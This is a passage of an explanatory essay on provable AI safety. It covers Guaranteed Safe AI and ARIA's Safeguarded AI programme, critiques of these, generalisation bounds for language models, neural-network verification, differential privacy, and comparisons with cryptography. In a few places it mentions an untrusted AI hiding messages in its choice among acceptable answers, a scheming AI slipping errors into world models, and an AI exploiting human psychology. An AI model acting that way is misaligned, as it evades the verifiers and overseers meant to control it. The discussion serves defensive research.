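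## What would Guaranteed Safe AI have to prove and compute?

Scientist AI's guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the network it is meant to check. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, Bengio among them, described a family of designs that keep the two apart, which they call *Guaranteed Safe AI*. A powerful AI system doesn't act on the world directly. It submits each plan or program to a procedure with three parts:

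- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* works out whether an output meets the specification in the world model, and with what probability.

Suppose an AI plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model would cover demand, weather and equipment failures, and the specification might forbid blackouts. The verifier might then prove that the plan causes a blackout with probability at most one in a million, so nobody would have to understand or trust the AI that wrote it.

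But the one-in-a-million figure is a probability within the model. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the real risk could be slightly over 1%, and proving a figure of one in a billion instead would barely lower it. Counter mode's bound has a similar weakness because part of it depends on a conjecture about the cipher.

The world model has to be *sound*, which means that it allows for everything that can really happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. This can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature, and the verifier then checks the worst case that the model permits. But a model that is too cautious makes the result useless. A model that allows any temperature is sound,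 but its bound is vacuous for every plan that heat could ruin.

### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much assurance it could provide. In outline, the grades run like this:

| Part | Weak versions | Intermediate versions | Strong versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics, or guarantees that hold in every possible world |
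| Safety specification | None, or whatever human ratings imply | Rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets | Formal statements that people have checked |
| Verifier | Tests on selected cases | Estimates that approach the true risk with unlimited computation | Estimates with a known error after a given amount of computation, or a proof that limits the risk |

An intermediate verifier gives only an asymptotic guarantee. Many methods for estimating probabilities run random simulations of a model and are certain to approach the right answer eventually, but nobody knows how fast, so the estimate could still be far off after a week of computing.

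If the simulation runs are independent and N runs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the risk of failure in the model is at most about 3/N. Establishing a limit of one in a million with that confidence therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. A proof covers every run that the model allows, so it needs no sampling.

The verifier may also have to restrict the AI's choices. An untrusted system could hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. If 1,024 schedules were acceptable, for example, its choice among them could carry ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls a single bit.

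### Proofs against a superintelligent opponent

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. It also doesn't matter who found a proof, because a simple program can check it. The checker for the proof language MetaMath is 300 lines of Python.

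In their plan, powerful software would come with a machine-readable proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would run only software with such a proof. Someone who wanted to release an engineered virus would face a check at every stage, because the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety. Most of these programs would be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which the two consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code with proofs, while humans, with AI assistance, kept control of the specifications.

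They are right that no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. But a proven theorem constrains an opponent only as far as it describes the real machine, and an attacker who can't break the proof can look for something it leaves out. Attackers did this to TLS by exploiting padding, which Krawczyk's model had left out.

Tegmark and Omohundro also think that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability. But Yang and colleagues knew of no feasible attack on the Blum–Blum–Shub cryptographic generator, even at sizes where its proof guarantees nothing. This is some evidence that human attackers can fail to find a vulnerability where no proof rules one out, but very little evidence that superintelligent attackers would fail.

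### ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand how an autonomous agent affects the world and keep the agent within agreed limits. It aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams then started work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

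In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant.

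ARIA also dropped a second funding round for physical applications. The round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available, which the agency now considers false.

Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went towards general tools for writing and checking formal models.

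The applications now start with cybersecurity, where the need has become urgent. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a carefully audited operating system. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A later round, listed in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5–3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group of attackers tests their work. The programme ends in late 2027.

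The tools are supposed to handle numerical limits on harm, such as an upper bound on how likely a bad outcome is compared with doing nothing. One way to prove such a bound is with a certificate called a *supermartingale*, which works in much the same way as the guarantee for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail:

1. Give every possible state of the system a danger score of zero or more, with a score of at least 1 for every unsafe state.
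2. Show that, from any safe state, the score never rises on average at the next step.
3. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the score at the start. If the system starts at 0.001, the limit is one in a thousand, however long it runs.

Finding a suitable score is hard, but Ammann expects trained neural networks to propose such certificates and a small, trusted program to check them. This would give a concrete guarantee for the model. ARIA is funding research on this method.

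Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a working system with a numerical limit on the risk of physical harm. The page describes the programme's demonstrations as still in the future. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to develop and test these uses.

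The strongest results so far are proofs that software is correct, with no probability attached. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers failed to break. In 2026 the organisation behind Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This theorem needs no model of the outside world because it holds for every possible file, provided the computer runs the program correctly.

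### Are models of the physical world too rough?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't give strong guarantees about physical events. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. Their guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

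Dickson adds that no one has proved that self-driving cars won't crash, even though companies have invested heavily in making them safe. For AI in the physical world, he expects that guarantees will, at best, cover rough approximations over short periods.

Ammann grants that every guarantee is about a model, but she thinks a rough model can be enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot played well against people. She acknowledges, however, that nobody has a certified limit on how far those springs differ from real rubber. The robot is good evidence that simple models can support good performance, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how wrong those models might be.

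She also thinks guarantees over short periods can be useful. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs a machine, and a simpler, more cautious backup is ready to take over. At each step, the verifier only has to predict whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety a couple of steps later. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once. The designers must still know which states the backup can recover from.

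In the comments on the essay, Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. This is more promising than verifying existing systems. It works best for software and machines, because engineers can't redesign the weather or a system's users.

Research on AI agents gives each side some support. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that monitoring during use is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. A backup controller can often bring a machine to a safe stop, but an agent that has already made half of a set of payments may have no safe state to return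 to.

### Can a sound model also be useful?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and his colleagues drafted their proposal. They offered him co-authorship, but he doesn't believe the proposal's core claims. He finds it "risible" to claim that a model can be sound and still give non-vacuous bounds, or that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties.

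A DNA synthesis machine that won't make anything harmful is a good test of this objection, and Dickson and Ammann disagree about it. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating a whole human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it's enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That means modelling pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of the cell's surface. Making the model sound means that the test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

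This makes the problem far smaller but does not resolve Hatfield-Dodds's doubt on this example. The test is sound only if the model never underestimates how two proteins interact, which itself needs a guarantee. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a DNA sequence can cause harm in other ways. Ammann herself says that her wider plan for biological security is too hard for current capabilities.

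His objection to monitoring is weaker. He considers monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. But a proof limits the risk only while the model fits the world, and monitoring can reveal when it no longer does.

### Narrow domains and broad claims

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates of the approach talk about closed and well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He admits that different people often make the two arguments.

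Ammann accepts the narrow scope. She doesn't consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. She argues that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. Parties that don't trust each other could also check the same proof independently.

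These are good reasons to fund the work, but they support a much smaller project than Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Ammann also says the approach is for AI that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, for example because it could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. The design can avoid needing such a model only by keeping the AI out of open conversation and restricting it to outputs a verifier can check, which would exclude much of what people now use AI for.

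Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. ARIA may provide one for software, where its teams can write down the rules of the system they are verifying, but that would leave his doubts about the physical world largely unanswered.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verified code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

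AI has changed this quickly. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Models have improved much since then. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal methods specialist, using consumer AI subscriptions, built and verified a system from the application down to a finished chip design in five weeks. The specialist doesn't claim that others would get the same result, but concludes that machine verification used to be an extra burden and is now what makes AI-written code usable at this speed.

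Machine checking also catches errors in proofs that human readers miss, a problem cryptographers know well. Readers missed the gap in OAEP's proof for seven years and the error in OCB2's for fourteen. A proof checker would have rejected both proofs if someone had written them in a form it could read. But it would not have detected that Krawczyk's model of TLS left out padding.

The zlib theorem shows how much depends on the specification. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, since compressing and then decompressing a file would give back the original. The theorem also doesn't cover corrupted files that no compressor produced, which an attacker might send. A proof can cover requirements like these only after someone has thought of them and written them down.

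AI can help write specifications, but less reliably than it writes proofs. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, automatic translations from ordinary language into formal statements usually have the right form but often have the wrong meaning, so verification that relies on them can give false assurance. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proving gets easier. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can check the work of many AI agents.

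Making proofs easier to produce helps even less with the world model. Ammann hopes that AI will draft models and extract hypotheses from the scientific literature, but she wants people to be able to audit the results, because a scheming AI could otherwise introduce errors. Dickson doubted that AI would greatly improve such models before it was too late, and progress in theorem proving doesn't resolve that doubt. In the power-station example, engineers have to use records and physical tests to estimate the chance that a transformer fails during a heatwave. If their estimate is ten times too low, the verifier will prove an incorrect limit on blackouts, and the proof checker will accept the proof.

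## How strong are the bounds already computed for real neural networks?

Proofs about a neural network itself mostly don't depend on a model of the physical world, because anyone who has the network's file can read every weight. Researchers have computed numerical upper bounds of this kind on how much worse a network does on new data, how far a small change to the input can mislead it, how much it reveals about its training data, and how often it is wrong over all possible inputs.

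### Generalisation bounds

A network that does well on its training data may simply have memorised it. A generalisation bound limits how much worse it can do on new data from the same source. In a simple version, someone fixes a code for describing networks before seeing the data. If the trained network's description is L bits long and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1−δ the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most

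√((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound is good if the network's description is short compared with the amount of data. For a network with 471,000 weights trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, L is about 15 million at 32 bits per weight, and the formula allows the error rate to rise by 970 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that classical bounds are often vacuous for modern networks, largely because the networks have so many parameters.

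In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed a useful bound for a network of exactly this size. They replaced each trained weight with a random value near it, and made the random spread as wide as they could without spoiling the predictions. Most digits of each weight then don't matter, so describing the network takes about 7,400 bits instead of 15 million. The network had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They proved that its error rate was at most 16.1%, and measured 3.4%. When they trained a similar network on random labels, which it could only memorise, the bound correctly rose above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

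Language models need a different measure of error because they give a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. A model that gives equal probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of ln V nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

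Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. This left so few examples that they had to compress the models severely, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, after ordinary rounding of the weights to between two and four bits.

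### One bound worked through

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and gave a worked example. Their theorem limits how far a rounded version of the model can exceed the original model's training loss on average:

C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss caused by rounding), where C = (N/D)·b·ln 2.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, b is the number of bits kept per parameter, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. C also includes a term for the probability that the bound fails, but that term is negligible with this much data.

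The example uses 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. It keeps three bits per parameter and has a vocabulary of 50,000. C is therefore 1/20 × 3 × 0.693, or 0.104, and the terms come to:

| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | The model's description length | 1.12 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in some random guessing, so that no single loss is unlimited | 0.46 |
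| Σ√C, with Σ = 0.1 | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Rounding | Less precise weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.71 |

Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and get about 1.8. They measured Σ to be closer to 0.3 than 0.1, but the difference adds less than 0.1 nats.

The training loss is about 2 nats, and the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14%. This falls to about 2% at 3.8 nats and 0.002% for random guessing. The bound therefore proves that the model has learned a great deal, but it is loose, because the measured gap between training and test loss tends to be extremely small.

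They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, rounded to four bits per parameter. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked properly after rounding. The bound improved with model size, but its largest term did not, because C stays the same as long as the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter do.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduced that term by describing how a model was trained instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, and a teacher model picks one. Recording only the picks is enough to rebuild the student, and each pick takes few bits if the two models make similar predictions. The record takes roughly one bit per parameter. With b = 1, no rounding and Σ = 0.1, the formula gives a gap of 0.66 nats instead of 1.71.

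For models of up to about a billion parameters, this method beats even a hypothetical four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. The bits per parameter also fall as models grow. Qiu and colleagues note that the guaranteed gap would vanish if this trend continued. That extrapolation is an asymptotic claim based on a fitted line, although each point on their curve is a concrete guarantee.

The bound covers the student, which imitates the original model imperfectly. The theorem only requires that a short description exist, so nobody has to write out the record. Finding the right picks would take time exponential in the disagreement between the models, but that is harmless here, unlike in cryptography, where attacks that exist but that nobody can find caused trouble.

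A non-vacuous bound can still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Random guessing would score 15.62, and the model's measured score is 7.37. The bound guarantees that the model typically gives the right token 1.7 times the probability that random guessing would. When calculated with less data, the bound was vacuous.

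Researchers have also started to extend such bounds beyond pretraining, for example in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). But the token-level bounds for pretraining limit only the average loss on a new next token drawn after each context in the training data, so they don't apply to a conversation unlike any of those contexts.

### Verifying that small changes don't matter

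A change too small for anyone to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. A verifier tries to prove that no change up to a given size does this to a particular image. It calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer. If the final ranges are too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain neuron is active, and tries again. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

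*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the latest report on an annual competition in which developers compare their verification tools. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Each colour value could change by at most one level on a scale of 255.

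The report also gives results for networks trained specifically to be robust and verifiable. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

| Test images | Largest change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under every allowed change | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
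| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network for provable robustness lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the one trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57% correctly. The wider network in the second row is more accurate on unaltered images than the narrower one, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. This is at least partly because the verifier ran out of time more often, which leaves open whether an attack exists on those images.

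Verifiers can also be wrong. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track but gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Seven other tools gave wrong answers or failed to support a claimed counterexample, one of them 955 times because of a last-minute bug. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with rounded numbers. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

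*Randomised smoothing* scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the network gives that answer on a fraction p of noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the most common answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 84% guarantee the answer against any change smaller than about 0.5.

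Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5 by running the network on many noisy copies of each one. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had reached 71% by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. Certifying one image can take 100,000 runs of the network, and the result holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. A distance of 0.5 is small, since spreading it evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each colour value by a third of a level on a scale of 0 to 255.

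### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Suppose two datasets D and D′ differ in one record. A training method A is (ε, δ)-private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) is in S] + δ.

This ε is a privacy parameter that can be larger than 1, so it isn't an error rate. The δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts out believing there's a 50% chance that your record was in the data can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1+e^ε) after seeing the model.

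*VaultGemma* (2025) introduces a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from start to finish. According to the paper, private fine-tuning alone leaves the much larger pretraining dataset at risk. Google reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1×10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The US Census Bureau used a far larger ε, 19.61, for the redistricting data from its 2020 census.

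| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Attacker's highest estimate, starting from 50% | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | Often described as strong protection |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | VaultGemma, per sequence |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | Common in research on private training |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | above 99.9999% | 2020 US redistricting data |

The bound in the last row guarantees an individual almost no protection. The real risk may be much smaller than the bound allows, because ε must hold for the worst possible record and the best possible attacker. VaultGemma's figure also covers only one sequence at a time, so someone whose details appear in ten sequences is protected only with ε = 20.

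Private training limits how far each record can push the weights at each step, then adds random noise. Each step still leaks a little information, and the proof has to add up the leaks over thousands of steps. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues showed how much the bound depends on the method of adding. For 10,000 steps with the same noise, the best general theorem of the time gave ε = 9.34, and their new accounting method gave 1.26. This lowered the limit on the factor by which one record can change the probability of an outcome, e^ε, from about 11,000 to 3.5 without any change to the algorithm. Coron's proof for FDH signatures similarly tightened a bound without changing the signature scheme.

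An *audit* gives a lower bound on the privacy loss. The auditor plants unusual records in the training data, attacks the model to find out whether they were there, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) reports audits of image classifiers and of the language model Gemma 2 fine-tuned on conversations. For Gemma 2, the planted records used tokens that never appear in the conversations.

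The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, although developers usually release only the final version. The paper proposes a simple estimate for an attacker who sees only the final model, and the audit results matched it fairly well. The paper also found a large gap between the proved limits and what the audits could detect. Hiding the intermediate models might explain much of this gap, but weak attacks might too. The estimate isn't a guarantee, because it is too low for some artificial examples.

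Privacy also makes models less useful. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma is still less useful than current non-private models and describes it as comparable in usefulness to those from about five years earlier.

### Short proofs from understanding a network

The surest way to prove a network's accuracy on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6×10^18 four-token prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's inner workings leads to shorter proofs.

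The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, with about 8,000 weights each, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer's *attention* mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These networks learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copy the number with the most weight.

This structure lets a proof skip most inputs. Gross and colleagues showed that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever is left over.

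| Proof | Computing operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about less important parts | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining the worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Each further reduction in computation lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right.

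The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a network separately, each error was small. But they couldn't explain why the errors didn't reinforce one another, so the proof had to assume they did. The limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless. These networks have only one layer, and a language model has dozens in which errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for typical-case estimates instead of worst-case proofs, but that would give up the guarantee.

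So far the method has been more useful for judging explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a test for any such explanation, since a more faithful one should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

### What these properties have to do with catastrophic harm

A bound on average loss doesn't rule out rare disasters. In the worked example, mixing in random guessing limits the loss on any one token to about 13 nats. An average rise of 1.7 nats could therefore come from a model that reaches this limit on about 15% of tokens and does as well as before on the rest. As with debate, the bound doesn't determine which tokens those are. Even a gap of zero would only show that the model predicts text well, a skill it would also need to write malware.

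Verification comes closest to physical safety when a network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. In a verification competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days or never finished, but the time limit is now under two minutes. The properties in these problems cover whole ranges of positions and speeds, so they are much more meaningful than a guarantee about one photograph.

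Language is harder to put in this form. The competition benchmark safeNLP involves recognising when a user asks, for example, whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier then checks that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new paraphrase could land outside the box, and nobody knows how to draw one that contains every way of asking for help with a weapon. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

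Differential privacy protects individual records, but a dangerous recipe usually appears in many documents. If a recipe appears in 100 training sequences, VaultGemma's guarantee for all of them together has ε = 200, which is no protection. The method should work this way, because a useful model has to learn what many documents have in common.

Compact proofs are more flexible in principle, since Gross and colleagues' theorem works for any formally defined score. Guaranteed Safe AI could use such proofs to check neural networks directly. But someone would first have to define a score that measures harm, and the proof would still bound only the average score.

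In its *Learning Theory* research agenda, UK AISI warns that average-case arguments give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. It asks whether theory could bound the largest harm a system's mistakes could cause, from a typo in a medical note to a hundredfold overdose or help with a biological attack. It lists this among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

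## What carries over from cryptography, and what should a guarantee state?

UK AISI's question about the largest possible harm is hard to turn into a theorem, partly because nobody has an exact definition of "harm". Cryptographers can usually define exactly what an attacker has to do to win. Their proofs also start from problems that people have tried to solve for decades, and they can usually make a scheme much safer by choosing a somewhat larger key. AI researchers who borrow the methods of provable security need substitutes for these advantages, and so far they have found only some.

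### What counts as a break

A forger breaks a signature scheme by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. Anyone can check whether that has happened, and the definition doesn't depend on what the forger wants.

Some AI guarantees are just as exact, such as the bounds on a language model's loss, although these concern text prediction and not harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define failure exactly in their debate theorem, where Alice is wrong if her answer differs from the one that the full argument, with a human judgement at every leaf, would support. Under that definition, a falsehood that human judges reliably accept counts as a correct answer. The Scientist AI theorem and Guaranteed Safe AI both leave it to the designers to describe the harmful event.

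Such a description can be hard to write even for a simple object. In 2024 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, offered to bet that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced a lock with a proof that it can't be picked. People soon asked what would count as picking, and whether it would include using a custom-built device that does something no locksmith would recognise.

Wei Dai, who wrote the widely used cryptographic library Crypto++, argues in his 2012 post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* that a fully general definition of security has to refer to people's goals. Suppose he builds an impregnable fortress around his property, and an AI then talks him out of his own goals with an argument that is convincing but wrong. Nobody has broken in, but it is unclear whether his property is still secure. Dai concludes that defining security in full generality is about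 as hard as building an AI with good goals.

### Assumptions that people have attacked

Anyone who found a fast way to factor large numbers could become famous or rich, so decades of failed attempts are evidence that factoring is hard. Every RSA user also relies on this same assumption, which a single fast factoring algorithm could refute.

Guarantees about AI training depend on a different kind of assumption, one about a particular training process. Examples are that debate training reaches an equilibrium, or that training doesn't make dangerous Predictors much more common. A developer who changes the network or the data may have to test these assumptions again, so evidence for them builds up more slowly than it did for the assumption that factoring is hard.

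Hard problems such as factoring protect cryptographic systems from attackers, but in ordinary debate they can protect a dishonest debater, when the honest debater would have to solve one to find the false step. Prover-estimator debate removes this advantage, but it doesn't make hardness a defence against dishonest debaters.

Several guarantees for neural networks need no hardness assumption. Dziugaite and Roy's bound on a digit classifier's error rate requires only that the images be independent samples from one source, and differential privacy holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. No new algorithm could overturn either result. Every bound for AES, by contrast, relies on a conjecture about AES. The AI guarantees are stronger than the cryptographic ones in this respect, although they cover much less of what people worry about.

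### The price of more safety

The signature scheme MQDSS needed 49 more rounds, an increase of 36%, to raise the work required for the known forgery from 2^95 to 2^128 hash computations. The extra rounds add about a third to the signer's work while multiplying the forger's by billions.

The debate theorem offers no such favorable trade-off. To lower the guaranteed error rate from 5% to 0.05% with the same arguments, the developer has to make ε a hundred times smaller. This makes the bound on the number of queries 10,000 times larger and requires Alice's best strategy to be a hundred times more reliable. Other guarantees make the system less useful. Image classifiers that withstand larger changes label fewer unaltered images correctly, and private language models are years behind ordinary ones.

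Dai once hoped to make the future safer by working on computer security, but gave up partly because the economics seemed to favour attackers "in every field except cryptography". He noted that even security software such as OpenSSL had flaws that opened holes in the systems running it. Cheap AI-written proofs may have improved the defenders' position since then, at least for ordinary software such as zlib, but they don't give developers of neural networks anything comparable to a key length.

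### Wei Dai's doubts about provable safety

Dai also has first-hand experience with provable security. According to the encyclopedia article *Wei Dai*, he co-proposed a message authentication algorithm called VMAC. In an August 2024 comment on "Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects", an essay by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, he warned that his experience was more than a decade old.

Dai fears that someone will produce a safety proof for an AI design, and that the proof or its definition of safety will turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers still make both kinds of mistake after decades of practice. Dai expects proofs about a general AI to be much more error-prone, and he doesn't think there will be decades in which to improve them.

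Omohundro replied that AI-driven attacks on banking, voting and communications were coming anyway, and that defences without formal, proven rules would probably fail. He suggested starting with precise versions of social mechanisms such as prediction markets and new voting methods. Dai thought this was feasible but much less ambitious. A correct voting program would not prevent AI-made bioweapons or stop an AI from manipulating voters.

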